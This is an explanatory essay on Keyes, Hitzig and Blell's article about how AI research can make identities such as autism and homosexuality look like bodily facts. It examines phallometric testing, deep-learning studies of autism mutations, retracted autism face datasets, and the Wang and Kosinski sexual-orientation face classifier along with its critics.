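# "Truth from the Machine": Os Keyes, Zoë Hitzig and Mwenza Blell on AI and the materialization of identity

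## What does the paper argue, and what does "materialization" mean?

*Truth from the machine: artificial intelligence and the materialization of identity*, by Os Keyes, Zoë Hitzig and Mwenza Blell, is an article about scientists who use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for human identities in the body. It appeared in the journal *Interdisciplinary Science Reviews* in March 2021. Its two case studies are about autism and homosexuality. The authors argue that this research can make a disputed idea about a group of people look like a fact of nature, and that harmful ideas may gain public standing as a result.

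The three came from different fields. Keyes, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, studied how identity, infrastructure and power affect one another, and had published a 2018 critique of software that assigns people a gender. Hitzig was a doctoral candidate in economics at Harvard. Blell, a biosocial anthropologist with a fellowship at Newcastle University, used ethnography (close observation of people in their own settings) to study injustices that are hard to see and change.

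Their article appeared in "AI and its Discontents", a special issue of ten pieces by critics of AI. The editor, Shunryu Colin Garvey, a scholar of science and technology studies, described it as an inquiry into how the natural sciences change when investigators use AI's quantitative techniques to "discover" qualitative, social things such as disease and sexuality. The scare quotes are Garvey's. Keyes, Hitzig and Blell suspect that researchers have themselves created some of what they claim to discover.

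### Essentialism, naturalization and reification

The terms essentialism, naturalization and reification recur in this debate. Essentialism is the belief that members of a category share an inner nature that makes them what they are. For example, many parents dress baby girls in pink, and many small girls come to prefer it. Someone who thinks an inner nature shared by girls draws them to pink holds an essentialist belief. Naturalization means presenting something shaped by history and society as a fact of nature, as when a toy company explains its pink packaging by female biology and leaves out the decades of marketing. Reification means treating an abstract or invented category as a thing that exists independently. A psychologist reifies girlishness if she scores children on their pink toys and clothes, then describes the score as an amount of "girlishness" inside the child that causes the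 preferences.

Research on "gaydar", the ability to judge a stranger's sexual orientation from indirect cues, is a real example. Psychologists found that people guess better than chance from photographs of faces, even after seeing a face for only 50 milliseconds. Because the researchers had cropped the pictures and excluded jewellery, glasses and facial hair, many in the field concluded that the remaining signal must lie in the structure of the face, and so be innate. Vasilovsky (2018), in *Aesthetic as genetic*, disputes this inference, because a picture without earrings is "still a photograph of a man in the world", who has groomed himself and composed his expression. One article on women's faces credited "facial features" in its title, although it was hairstyles that significantly improved the guesses. On this view, researchers took signals that gay and lesbian people had learned from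 one another and redescribed them as anatomy. Vasilovsky claims only that the biological reading is one of many that fit the data, and does not prove that bone structure plays no part.

### The phallometric test

Materialization is the process by which instruments and research practices make a social category appear to be a physical property of bodies. Keyes, Hitzig and Blell cite *For Men Arousal is Orientation*, a 2015 article on materialization by the sociologists Tom Waidzunas and Steven Epstein. The article is about a device that measures erections.

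The device began as a kind of lie detector. According to Waidzunas (2009), in *Measuring Desire*, the Czechoslovak military believed after the Second World War that soldiers were pretending to be homosexual to escape service. To test the soldiers, the sexologist Kurt Freund sealed a glass tube around the base of each man's penis and showed him slides of nude men and women. As the penis swelled, it displaced air in the tube, and a pen traced the change on a rotating drum. Freund's team compared the traces to judge whether the soldier was predominantly homosexual or heterosexual, and so whether he should go back to the ranks.

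This instrument, the penile plethysmograph, measures changes in volume. The investigator infers arousal from volume, and orientation from arousal. These inferences were difficult from the start. Some men could suppress an erection or produce one by flexing muscles, so Freund checked the traces for jagged lines, a sign of "pumping", and gave his subjects testosterone and wine beforehand to stop them holding back. In 1966 the British sexologist John Bancroft introduced a simpler device, an expandable ring that measures girth. Freund and a colleague, Nathaniel McConaghy, tested both devices on the same men and found that at low levels of arousal the penis lengthens first, while its girth tends to shrink slightly. Early arousal could therefore show as a rise on the volume device and a small fall on the ring. Most laboratories chose the ring anyway because it was easier to use, so what they counted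 as desire depended partly on convenience.

Waidzunas and Epstein argue that the test "materializes" male desire "through a particular conjoining of bodies, knowledge, and technology". Vogler (2018) quotes this passage in *Ruling Sexuality*, a study of how American courts establish a person's sexuality. Waidzunas and Epstein say the test works only if one already accepts what they call a technosexual script, a shared story about sex into which a technology fits. In this script, a normal man responds mechanically to pictures, his arousal lies entirely in his erection, and a flaccid penis can never mean desire.

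Vogler shows that people in the courtroom rarely examine the script. An Illinois appellate court held in 2006 that the link between engorgement and arousal was a matter of common sense, and that experts could reasonably rely on the test. The clinical director of the state's programme for sexually violent offenders told Vogler that the most common problem was a man who showed no arousal to anything. Since such a man would have to be asexual, "which isn't very likely", the director concluded that the test had failed to capture his arousal. An erection thus counts as evidence of desire, but its absence doesn't count against it. The test can also go unquestioned in the medical literature. *International overview of phallometric testing for sexual offending behaviour and sexual risk* (Bickle, Cameron and colleagues, 2021) calls phallometry an objective method of assessing male arousal, and reports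 that in some jurisdictions it enters into decisions about release from custody.

Courts have other ways to determine someone's sexuality. Vogler found that when people seek asylum in the United States from anti-gay persecution, immigration judges rely mostly on the applicant's life story. One judge in Chicago believed a Ghanaian man who said he was gay, although he had recently tried to have sex with a woman, reasoning that a gay man in Ghana might well do that to protect himself. Officials in some other countries have used the plethysmograph on asylum seekers, as Undark's *Researchers Revisit Male Bisexuality — and Draw Critics* (2020) notes.

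In 2005, people argued publicly over whether arousal could be equated with orientation. Psychologists tested 30 heterosexual, 33 bisexual and 38 homosexual men for *Sexual arousal patterns of bisexual men* (2005). The bisexual men reported arousal to both sexes, but most had genital readings like those of homosexual men, and some had readings like those of heterosexual men. The psychologists concluded that male bisexuality was mainly a style of interpreting or reporting arousal. Michael Bailey, the primary researcher, went further and said that "for men arousal is orientation". The blogger behind Mixing Memory quoted this remark with scorn in *Does Male Bisexuality Exist?* (2005), and Waidzunas and Epstein later used it as their title. In Gay City News' *Firestorm Over Bisexuality in Times*, Matt Foreman of the National Gay and Lesbian Task Force complained that the *New York Times* report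 on the study had equated orientation with arousal "as supposedly measured by a crude device".

Waidzunas and Epstein's subtitle also contains the phrase "bodily truthing". The history of the test suggests that this means trusting the body's responses over what the person says. Freund's soldiers said that they were gay and Bailey's subjects said that they were bisexual, but in both cases the investigators relied on the trace instead.

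### The argument in steps

Keyes, Hitzig and Blell make a similar case about AI. Their abstract contains only part of the argument below. The steps marked as reconstructed fill the gaps, and the authors might word them differently.

1. Researchers take a contested category, such as "autistic" or "homosexual", and use it as a training label, sorting their examples into people who have it and people who do not. (Reconstructed.)
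2. A classifier, meaning a program trained on labelled examples to assign new cases to categories, picks up some bodily feature that goes with the label. (Partly reconstructed. The authors do write that in their cases AI forms part of scientific attempts "to find, and fix, forms of identity".)
3. The researchers present the correlation as a discovery about what such people are. (Partly reconstructed. The authors write that AI in research on identity and personality "can naturalise and reinforce biases".)
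4. Because people see AI as a source of truth and scientific knowledge, the result may lend the idea public legitimacy. (Stated.)
5. People in the category suffer for it. (Partly reconstructed. The authors call the ideas "harmful" in the abstract but do not explain there how the harm comes about.)

In the second step, "fix" can mean either to pin down or to repair. Both senses suit the case studies, since doctors have tried to cure homosexuality as well as autism.

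Critics of AI usually raise two concerns separately. Public policy scholars worry that AI discriminates against people because of who they are, while those who study science worry that it may send research in the wrong direction. The authors hold that these concerns "are not distinct", probably because the same mistake can cause both problems. A laboratory that mistakes a label with a social history for a natural kind misunderstands its own findings, and the people who bear the label live with the consequences.

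If that is right, a more accurate model would not help, because accuracy here means agreement with the labels. A plethysmograph that always matched what men said about themselves would not explain why a society sorts people by the sex of those they desire, or show whether the sorting should decide who serves in the army. It would, however, make the sorting look more like anatomy. The usual remedy for a discriminatory system, improving its performance on the group it gets wrong, would strengthen this appearance, which the authors object to. Accuracy still matters, because a bad classifier does damage of its own and persistent failure can be a sign that a category is not coherent.

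Freund needed no AI, but AI may make the link between body and category harder to dispute. This point goes beyond the abstract. Freund had to commit to the theory that an erection indicates desire, which a sociologist or a defence lawyer can attack. The maker of a classifier needs no theory, because the program searches many measurements for patterns that correlate with the label. A critic may then have trouble finding out what the link is.

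### From legitimacy to harm

If research persuades the public that homosexuality has a basis in the body, studies of attitudes suggest that whether gay people end up worse off depends on which essentialist belief grows stronger. According to Vasilovsky's summary, the belief that sexual orientation is beyond a person's control is associated with more tolerance among heterosexual people, while the belief that gay and straight people are fundamentally distinct groups is associated with more prejudice. For the link with prejudice, Vasilovsky cites several studies, including Haslam and Levy's *Essentialist Beliefs About Homosexuality* (2006), which Keyes, Hitzig and Blell also cite. Vasilovsky cites a 2002 study by Hegarty for both findings.

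A headline about a machine that can recognize gay people might well encourage both the belief that they cannot help being gay and the belief that they are a different sort of person. Correlations between beliefs and attitudes do not show which belief would affect attitudes more, or whether the beliefs cause the attitudes. People who already dislike a group may prefer to think of its members as a separate kind. These studies also concern sexual orientation, so they do not directly support the argument about autism.

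Freund's career is evidence against any simple version of the last step. He used his device in aversion therapy, pairing erotic images with nausea-inducing drugs or noxious chemicals to rid men of homosexual desire. To his surprise, he could weaken their attraction to men but could not create attraction to women. The device, which had earlier helped send soldiers back to their barracks, thus helped persuade him that orientation does not change. He became an influential advocate of the reforms that led Czechoslovakia to decriminalize homosexuality in 1961.

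Vasilovsky would answer that tolerance won this way is insecure. Other people have used biological theories to argue that gay men and lesbians are genetically defective, or that a trait can be immutable and still deserve no legal protection. In an interview in the newsletter of the American Sociological Association's section on science, knowledge and technology (SKAT, 2015), Waidzunas suggested that gay rights could instead follow the model of religious freedom, which protects people in something widely accepted as fluid. That is a good reason not to base rights on biology, but it doesn't show that biological findings have done more harm than good so far. The abstract cautiously says "may", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence on attitudes supports.

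### The realist objection

A realist will say that a category can have a social history and still correspond to something in the body. People decide where "tall" begins, but height is still real. Some of the best evidence for this position comes from phallometric studies, which measure genital response. In 2020, *Robust evidence for bisexual orientation among men* reanalysed data from earlier studies and compared men's genital responses with their positions on the Kinsey scale, which runs from 0 (exclusively heterosexual) to 6 (exclusively homosexual). Among 474 men, the difference between the response to women and the response to men correlated with the scale at 0.838, where 1 would be a perfect match. The two measures therefore share about 70 percent of their variation (0.838 squared). Anyone who maintains that male sexual orientation has nothing to do with the body needs another explanation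 for this correlation.

Keyes and colleagues do not have to claim that. Even Vasilovsky, a firm critic of biological explanations, grants that bodies constrain how people give them meaning. The argument about materialization concerns what people infer from a bodily correlate, and on that question the laboratory evidence gives the realist less support. The 2020 analysis relied on the same kind of instrument as the 2005 study but reached the opposite conclusion, so anyone who had trusted the earlier readings over the men's own reports would have been wrong. The men's ratings of their own arousal also correlated more strongly with the Kinsey scale, at 0.916, than the genital measurements did. Part of that advantage may be spurious, since the ratings and the Kinsey scale are both self-reports, but the genital figure is also flawed because the researchers excluded men who did not become sufficiently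 aroused. Critics described in Undark doubt that measuring a man's response with a gauge around his penis, while he watches pornography someone else chose, reveals much about sexuality outside the laboratory.

The difficulty is clearer with women. In *A sex difference in the specificity of sexual arousal* (2004), psychologists reported that both heterosexual and homosexual women had strong genital arousal to male and female stimuli. If arousal were the same thing as orientation, nearly all of these women would be bisexual. The psychologists instead inferred that female arousal is organized differently from male arousal. They therefore relied on the women's own accounts to establish their orientation and treated the genital reading as a separate fact. The readings alone gave them no reason to trust the instrument for men but not for women.

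In the SKAT interview, Waidzunas adds another reply, borrowed from the philosopher Ian Hacking, that sciences of human beings have "looping effects." People learn how experts classify them and change how they live, so the science partly shapes what it measures. This is easy to believe of a haircut or the way a man poses for a dating profile, but much harder to believe of a gene variant, which a person carries before anyone has classified them. For gene variants, the critic has to rely on the simpler point that a variant can be more common among people with a given label even if the label doesn't name a single natural kind.

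## What happens when AI is used to look for autism in the body?

Researchers have already used AI to look for variants of this kind in the DNA of autistic children. Clinicians have no accepted biological test for autism. They watch how a person behaves, ask the person or the family about early development, and judge whether the evidence as a whole meets the criteria in a diagnostic manual. Some people who meet those criteria talk fluently and live independently, while others never speak and need care all day.

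The criteria also changed in 2013, when the fifth edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* replaced several separate diagnoses, including Asperger's syndrome, with a single autism spectrum. A person's diagnosis could change without any change in their body. People still argue about the spectrum. *Responding to Psychologist Uta Frith* (Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2026) describes how Frith's podcast appearance revived a debate about how far science should determine the way people define themselves.

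Because of this variety, researchers want a biomarker, a measurable biological sign of a condition, such as a gene variant or brain pattern. A reliable one might allow doctors to diagnose children earlier and depend less on impressions. It might also show whether people with the diagnosis have anything biological in common, or fall into groups that need different kinds of help.

### A search outside the genes

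Keyes, Hitzig and Blell cite one such search along with its press coverage. In *Whole-genome deep learning analysis identifies contribution of noncoding mutations to autism risk* (2019), Zhou, Park and colleagues studied 1,790 families in which one child was autistic and the parents and siblings were not. They focused on noncoding DNA, the roughly 98 percent of the genome that does not code for proteins. Parts of it regulate when and where genes are active.

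Every child has some mutations that neither parent carries. Zhou's team found about 79 in the average autistic child and 77 in the average sibling, so counting them helped little. The count rises with the parents' age, too. Two earlier studies had sorted such mutations into functional categories, and no single category differed significantly between autistic children and their siblings. The team therefore tried to estimate how disruptive each mutation is.

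They trained a neural network on laboratory data about where proteins attach to DNA and which chemical marks the DNA carries. The network predicts 2,002 such features from a stretch of DNA sequence. The team ran it on the same stretch with and without a mutation, and used the difference between the predictions to estimate the mutation's effect. A second network did the same for 232 features of RNA, the working copy that cells make of DNA.

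A simpler statistical model then combined the predictions into a "disease impact score". The team trained this model on 4,401 regulatory mutations from a database of disease mutations and on nearly a million rare variants from healthy people. A high score means that a mutation's predicted effects resemble those of known disease mutations. The team didn't train any of these programs on autism diagnoses, and used the diagnoses only at the end, to compare the scores of mutations in autistic children with those in their siblings, 127,140 mutations in all.

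The autistic children's mutations scored higher on average. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 0.9 percent of the time for the DNA scores and 0.02 percent of the time for the RNA scores. Both results remained significant after the team corrected for the many comparisons it made. When the team ranked 53 tissues by how strongly the difference showed up in their characteristic genes, the top eleven were all brain regions. The team also tested some high-scoring mutations in cells. Of the 59 stretches of DNA that were active in the cells, 57 behaved differently when they carried the autistic child's mutation. These tests confirm that the mutations can change gene activity, but they cannot establish that the mutations lead to autism.

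The effect was small. Zhou and colleagues estimated that new noncoding mutations explained 4.3 percent of the autism cases in these families, compared with 5.4 percent for mutations that disable a protein-coding gene. The 4.3 percent amounts to about 77 of the 1,790 autistic children, but the estimate comes from subtracting the background rate among siblings, so it does not identify which 77. For a quarter of the autistic children, the combined burden of these mutations corresponded to an odds ratio of 1.2, which would raise a 2 in 100 chance of being autistic to about 2.4 in 100, too small an increase for a doctor to base a diagnosis on.

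### From the article to the headline

Schultz (2019) announced the work for Princeton University in *Artificial intelligence detects a new class of mutations behind autism*. The headline suggests that a program had found what makes people autistic. The text is more careful in places, and says the results "do not reveal exact causes of cases of autism" but identify thousands of possible contributors. It also calls the study the first proof that mutations in regulatory DNA can cause a complex disease. The Simons Foundation, which helped fund the work and maintains the collection of family genomes, went further in *New Causes of Autism Found in ‘Junk’ DNA* (2019), which opens by saying that researchers using AI had demonstrated that such mutations can cause autism.

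The press officers' language follows the scientific abstract, which says that the analysis "reveals disease causality of noncoding mutations". This has some justification, because the mutations arise in a sperm, an egg or an embryo, so autism cannot have caused them. Comparing siblings also removes many differences between families. But a reader who sees only the headline will not learn that the mutations account for about one case in 23, or that the AI predicted biochemical effects without using data on who was autistic.

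### What the comparison can confirm

Keyes, Hitzig and Blell would probably object to the assumption, shared by the article and the headlines, that "autism" names one thing for geneticists to explain. (This is a reconstruction based on their argument.) Clinicians had sorted the children before the program scored any mutations. A difference between the two groups shows that the sorting tracks something biological, but not that the autistic children share an inner nature. If the team had instead compared children who had seen a speech therapist with siblings who had not, it might well have found some of the same mutations, but nobody would conclude that needing a speech therapist is a natural kind.

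The study is a fair test of a modest claim, that an autism diagnosis goes with some disruption of gene regulation. The scoring programs were not trained on anything about autism, so the autistic children could easily have scored no higher than their siblings, and the team would then have had to report that it found no link. For this reason, the stronger objection that critics often make, that a program trained on diagnoses can only reproduce them, doesn't apply to this study.

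In a note, Keyes, Hitzig and Blell partly excuse "these researchers", probably the geneticists, for glossing over the complex history of autism as a concept. They say autism researchers have long done so, often preferring "a linear history of new, improved truths inexorably overtaking old falsehoods". On that view, the current diagnosis is the most accurate one so far. But the 2013 merger was also the committee's decision about whom to group together, and a geneticist who takes the merged diagnosis for granted may mistake that decision for a discovery.

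Something similar can happen when researchers choose their data. Metcalf, who analysed 303 articles of big-data research on autism genetics from 2017 to 2021, argues that biobanks and other repositories influence how scientists define the condition, because they limit which people and which variables can be studied. The collection used in Zhou's study, for example, admitted only families with no previous history of autism, which made new mutations easier to find. A team that studied families with several autistic members would be studying a different autism, with more inherited variants, under the same name.

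None of this makes autism unreal. In *Dynamic Approaches*, the philosopher Kristien Hens (2021) takes a middle position, describing autism both as a diagnosis that arose at a specific place and time and as a set of characteristics that some people probably always had. We can therefore agree with realists that the characteristics are real without treating the current boundary of the diagnosis as natural.

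Genetic research can even weaken essentialism by splitting a category. Zhou and colleagues stress that the genetic causes vary greatly among autistic people, and that not all autistic children will have harmful noncoding mutations. They also found that autistic children with lower IQs carried more of one type of RNA-disrupting mutation. One of the team, Chandra Theesfeld, recalled a common saying that getting to know one autistic person tells you only about that person. "Genetically, it seems to be the same way," she told Schultz. The AI in this study produced evidence against a single autistic essence, although autism was still described as one thing in the headline.

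### Bruder's reading

In *KI als Medium und ›message‹ und die (Un-)Möglichkeit einer queeren Antwort*, an essay on autism and AI, Bruder discusses the 2021 article and goes well beyond it. Bruder says the authors argue that the discrimination does not originate in AI, which speeds up something already under way. In the German essay, he identifies this as "administrative violence" against individuals and groups. In an English version, he attributes a milder point to them, about existing lines of research that categorise people as deviant. The milder wording is closer to the article's abstract, which describes AI as one part of scientific attempts to find and fix identities. "Administrative violence" appears to be Bruder's own addition, since Anna Lauren Hoffmann, whom he cites for the idea, is not in the article's reference list.

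Bruder also links the two case studies through their treatments. Applied behaviour analysis, a method of training autistic children to behave in more typical ways, is closely related to therapies meant to make gay people straight. For this he relies on work by Margaret Gibson and Patty Douglas, whom Keyes, Hitzig and Blell do not cite either. The link fits Keyes, Hitzig and Blell's phrase "find, and fix", but their abstract does not show that they make it themselves.

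The paper's broadest claim about autism is that machine learning makes it look stable by playing down the differences between autistic people. This is plausible for a classifier, which has to give the same label to very different people. The claim fits Zhou's study poorly, because the programs in that study scored mutations and didn't assign people to groups.

Bruder also raises a difficulty for critics of biological explanations. The neurodiversity movement, which regards autism as a way of being, not a failure, has itself appealed to neurological difference, so autistic people may have their own reasons to welcome a finding that places autism in the brain. Bruder considers this appeal essentially emancipatory, but warns that it can help make the difference look fixed, and that others can then use the difference to discriminate.

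### "Automating autism"

In *Automating autism* (2020), published a year before the joint article, Keyes studied how people who work with AI describe autistic people, using two sets of texts. The first was 82 papers on diagnosing autism with machine learning, for instance from eye movements, gait or recordings of speech. Keyes found these by searching for papers that mentioned both autism and machine learning, then following their citations, an approach influenced by Waidzunas and Epstein's work on the phallometric test. The second was two years of marketing and press coverage of Daivergent, a company that employs autistic people to label data for AI.

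Keyes, who is autistic, used critical discourse analysis, a method of identifying assumptions about a group in texts and relating them to attitudes in the wider society. Keyes examined whether these texts treat autistic people as able to know things and communicate them, and concluded that both sets of texts portray autistic people as asocial, ignorant even of themselves, and so lacking in agency and personhood.

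One pair of researchers wrote that about half of people with autism can never "make useful speech". Another paper called the parents its "participants", although the data covered autistic people up to age 17. Daivergent's founders, who have autistic relatives, told reporters what autistic people enjoy and want. The reporters almost never quoted an autistic person. They praised the workers for doing repetitive tasks month after month and for being unlikely to leave.

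Other parts of the case are weaker. Keyes argues that using software to diagnose autism from video, without an interview, presupposes that autistic people cannot usefully communicate. But a two-year-old can't describe symptoms of any condition, and a doctor who orders a blood test does not imply that the patient has nothing to say. Keyes acknowledges that the denials of humanity are "largely indirect", and does not report how many of the 82 papers contain each kind of statement, so the analysis shows that demeaning descriptions occur in this literature but not how common they are.

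The 2020 paper also suggests that such descriptions do harm by making autistic people less credible, a link the later article's abstract does not make. Suppose an autistic man disputes the result of a diagnostic program. The usual principles of AI ethics, such as accountability and transparency, entitle him to an explanation and a hearing. But if the people hearing him believe that autistic people do not understand themselves, the hearing will do him little good. Keyes points to institutions where staff used painful punishments on autistic people. In later lawsuits, these people's testimony counted for less than that of doctors. Keyes claims only that the papers reinforce this existing problem "in a small way".

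Developers of diagnostic tools can reply that they are trying to help. Families often wait a long time for an assessment, and in many places a child needs a diagnosis to get support. A cheap and accurate screening tool could do a lot of good, even if its makers write clumsily about autism. This reply is strong, but it depends on what happens after the diagnosis. An early diagnosis helps a child if it leads to speech therapy or a suitable school, but not if it leads to a programme that punishes the child for harmless repetitive movements.

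Genetics makes even earlier assessment possible. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, has interviewed Jacob Vorstman about a clinic for children with a genetic predisposition to autism and related conditions. The clinic sees some of these children before any traits appear. This reverses the usual order, because the gene variant is identified before the behaviour, which may never appear. A family might get help sooner, but the child may also grow up being seen as a future autistic person when autism is only a probability.

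### The retracted face classifiers

Some later classifiers had the more basic problem that nobody knew whether their labels were correct. In 2019 a retired engineer, Gerald Piosenka, downloaded photographs of children from websites about autism and added others for comparison. He posted more than 2,900 faces online, half of them labelled autistic, and researchers used them to train neural networks to tell the two groups apart. According to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*, at least 90 publications cited some version of the dataset.

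Dorothy Bishop, an emeritus professor of developmental neuropsychology at Oxford, called the way he had made it "absolute bonkers". No one could confirm which of the children were autistic without knowing who they were. Their families probably had not agreed to let the pictures be used in research, either. A network could have scored well on such data just by learning how photographs on autism websites differ from other photographs.

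Springer Nature began retracting papers in November 2025 and had retracted 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters by the following March, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*. Many had appeared in computer science journals or conferences. Medical Brief reported that Tim Kersjes, the publisher's head of research integrity, suggested people in that field may be less alert to ethical and privacy concerns than those in psychiatry or paediatrics.

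The episode supports the suspicion that a technical result can gain scientific standing before anyone has checked what its labels mean. It offers less support for the deeper argument about the category, because Springer Nature objected to unreliable data and missing consent, and better data would meet both objections. Gail Alvares, a researcher at the Kids Research Institute Australia, told The Transmitter that faces cannot be used to diagnose autism, but that researchers can legitimately study a link between facial features and the diagnosis because the face and brain develop at around the same time in the womb. She would require a large, carefully controlled set of images, given with consent, of children with and without a clinically confirmed diagnosis. A classifier trained on those images would have trustworthy labels, but it would still learn to predict clinicians' judgement.

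## Can a machine read sexual orientation from a face?

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University also trained a face classifier, theirs to predict sexual orientation, and its results have held up better than those of the autism classifiers. Keyes, Hitzig and Blell discuss the paper describing it, *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (2018), in their case study of homosexuality. The debate about the classifier mixes up three claims, with much stronger evidence for some than for others: that dating photographs carry some sign of a person's orientation, that the sign lies in the anatomy of the face, and that the anatomy reveals what gay people essentially are.

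Wang and Kosinski collected 35,326 pictures from public profiles on an American dating website and sorted the users into gay and straight based on what they had reported about themselves. All the users were white and aged 18 to 40. Wang and Kosinski left out bisexual and non-binary people, although they grant in *Author Note*, a long reply to critics, that some bisexual users may have ended up in one of the two groups.

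Wang and Kosinski cropped each picture to the face and ran it through VGG-Face, a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognize 2,622 celebrities. Without its last layer, which names the celebrity, the network turns a face into 4,096 numbers that should be similar across photographs of the same person. They condensed these to 500 numbers and fitted two logistic regressions, one for men and one for women. A logistic regression is a standard formula that, in this case, weights each number and returns the probability that the person is gay.

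Given one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, the program gave the gay man the higher score 81 percent of the time. The figure for women was 71 percent. With five photographs of each person, it rose to 91 percent for men and 83 percent for women. Human judges who looked at the same kind of pictures were right 61 percent of the time for men and 54 percent for women. Guessing would give 50 percent.

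Wang and Kosinski also built a classifier that used only the positions of points on the eyes, nose, mouth, eyebrows and outline of the face. It did almost as well, and with the outline alone it reached 75 percent for men and 63 percent for women. They connected these results with prenatal hormone theory, which traces homosexuality to low exposure to androgens (male hormones) in male fetuses and high exposure in female ones. Because androgens also shape the face, the theory predicts that gay men will have slightly feminine faces and lesbians slightly masculine ones. In the averaged pictures, gay men did have narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men, and lesbians had larger jaws and smaller foreheads than straight women.

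### What 91 percent means

These percentages are AUCs, and an AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random member of the target group above a random non-member, not the share of people it labels correctly. For men, each comparison pairs one gay man with one straight man, but most men in a crowd are straight, and labeling them requires a threshold, a score above which to call a man gay.

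In a sample of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, a threshold that correctly classified 81 percent of gay men and 81 percent of straight men would flag about 57 of the gay men. It would also flag 19 percent of the 930 straight men, or about 177. Only 57 of the 234 flagged men, or 24 percent, would be gay. This accuracy is assumed for illustration and is probably generous. An AUC of 81 percent does not guarantee it, and if the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold equally accurate for both groups would be right only about 73 percent of the time.

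A popular rebuttal of the study underrates its program by comparing the program's AUC of 91 percent with a share of correct labels. Critics say that because about 93 percent of men are straight, a program that called everybody straight would do better. But that program would give every man the same score, so it could only guess which of two men is gay, and its AUC would be 50 percent.

Kosinski and Wang reply "That's correct" to this objection and explain why accuracy is a poor measure for rare groups. They concede too much, because by their own figures for 1,000 men, 23 of the 30 with the highest scores were gay. Labelling only those 30 as gay would misclassify seven straight men and miss 47 gay ones, for an accuracy of 94.6 percent. Labelling the top 100 as gay would correctly identify 47 gay men but reduce accuracy to 92.4 percent. The classifier therefore does carry information, but anyone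 who used it to pick out gay men from the general population would mislabel many straight men.

### The signal in the photographs

Dating photographs carry a signal of sexual orientation. In *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, Leuner (2018) rebuilt both classifiers with 20,910 new photographs of 10,372 people from many countries, labelling the users by the sex they were looking for. He also added a classifier that was given each face only as a grid of 25 coloured squares, too coarse to show a nose or a jaw.

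| Classifier | Photographs per person | AUC, men | AUC, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski, neural network | 1 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Leuner, neural network | 1 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Wang and Kosinski, neural network | 3 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Leuner, neural network | 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Leuner, face shape | 1 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Leuner, 25 coloured squares | 1 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

All of these scores are well above the 0.5 that guessing would give. But Wang and Kosinski's program did better with men, and Leuner's did better with women. This reversal is hard to explain if both programs detected the same fixed property of gay faces.

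Leuner's data also have a flaw like the one in the autism photographs. His straight users all came from a general dating site, while more than 90 percent of the pictures of gay users that he downloaded came from two sites for gay men or lesbians only. He acknowledges that different sites may compress images differently and that a program could detect the traces. Some of his programs' accuracy may therefore come from differences between the websites instead of between the people. This problem is less likely to explain Wang and Kosinski's result, because they took their main sample from one site and got similar accuracy on pictures from Facebook.

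### Bone structure or presentation

It is much less certain that the signal lies in anatomy. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell, who worked on machine learning at Google, and Alexander Todorov, who studied face perception at Princeton, proposed that the program had picked up grooming, style and camera habits. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions on topics such as makeup, glasses and beards.

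They used one rule to guess which of two women was a lesbian. If only one of them wore eyeshadow, they guessed that she was straight, and otherwise they flipped a coin. This was right 63 percent of the time. Adding six more questions, on topics such as long hair, lipstick and working outdoors, raised the score to 70 percent, compared with the 71 percent that Wang and Kosinski's network got from one photograph. They reported no such figure for men, for whom the network did better. The survey cannot show which cues the network used, but it does show that a score of 71 percent does not require information about bones.

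The survey also suggests simpler explanations for details that Wang and Kosinski had linked to hormones. The averaged face of straight men had darker skin, and Wang and Kosinski mentioned that testosterone stimulates the cells that produce pigment. In the survey, men attracted only to women were 29 percent more likely to work outdoors. Those under 31 were also 75 percent more likely than men attracted to men to have a beard, goatee or moustache, but the difference disappeared among men in their forties, a pattern that fashion explains more easily than prenatal hormones do.

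The outline of the jaw is harder to explain by fashion, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point to the camera angle. A selfie taken from slightly below enlarges the chin, shortens the nose and shrinks the forehead, which are the same differences that Wang and Kosinski had found between straight and gay men. Kosinski and Wang answer that a network trained to recognize the same person in different pictures should ignore such things. But the network doesn't completely ignore what changes between pictures. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, found that the numbers it produces can be used to tell whether a person is smiling, with 92 percent accuracy.

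Leuner tested several of these explanations, and his results count against any simple version of them. When he balanced the photographs so that equal numbers of gay and straight men had facial hair, the AUC for men fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. Balancing for glasses made as little difference. The upward or downward tilt of the head barely correlated with orientation (0.03 for men and 0.10 for women), although Leuner had already excluded pictures with a tilt of more than ten degrees.

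Leuner also ran his programs on portraits in which Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors had changed their own glasses, makeup, facial hair and camera angle to look stereotypically straight or gay. All three programs gave each person the same label in both portraits. Leuner calculated that this would happen by chance once in 512 tries, but his calculation treats the programs as independent. The test is also weak evidence because it used only six photographs of three people, who wore clothes of the same colour in similar light.

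Other results favour presentation. The 25 coloured squares contain no facial shape, yet they predicted orientation about as well as the shape measurements did. Leuner also found that the outline of the face, one of the best predictors for Wang and Kosinski, was the worst or tied for worst among the parts of the face. Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, masked dating photographs until only a thin border of background remained. A program could still classify people better than chance from that border, and also from three numbers giving the average brightness of the red, green and blue in a picture.

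These experiments show that much of the signal can come from outside the anatomy, but they do not rule out that some of it comes from the anatomy, and Leuner leaves that question open. Neither his study nor Wang and Kosinski's used pictures taken under standard conditions, with the same camera, light and expression, so neither could separate a person's facial anatomy from the way the person was photographed.

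Kosinski and Wang's last argument for anatomy, which they call perhaps the most important, is that the differences match what prenatal hormone theory predicts. They accept that this match does not prove the theory, but say it supports the validity of their findings. The support is weak because camera angles and grooming could produce the same averaged pictures. The match is evidence about hormones only if we already know that the pictures show anatomy.

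### From a correlate to an essence

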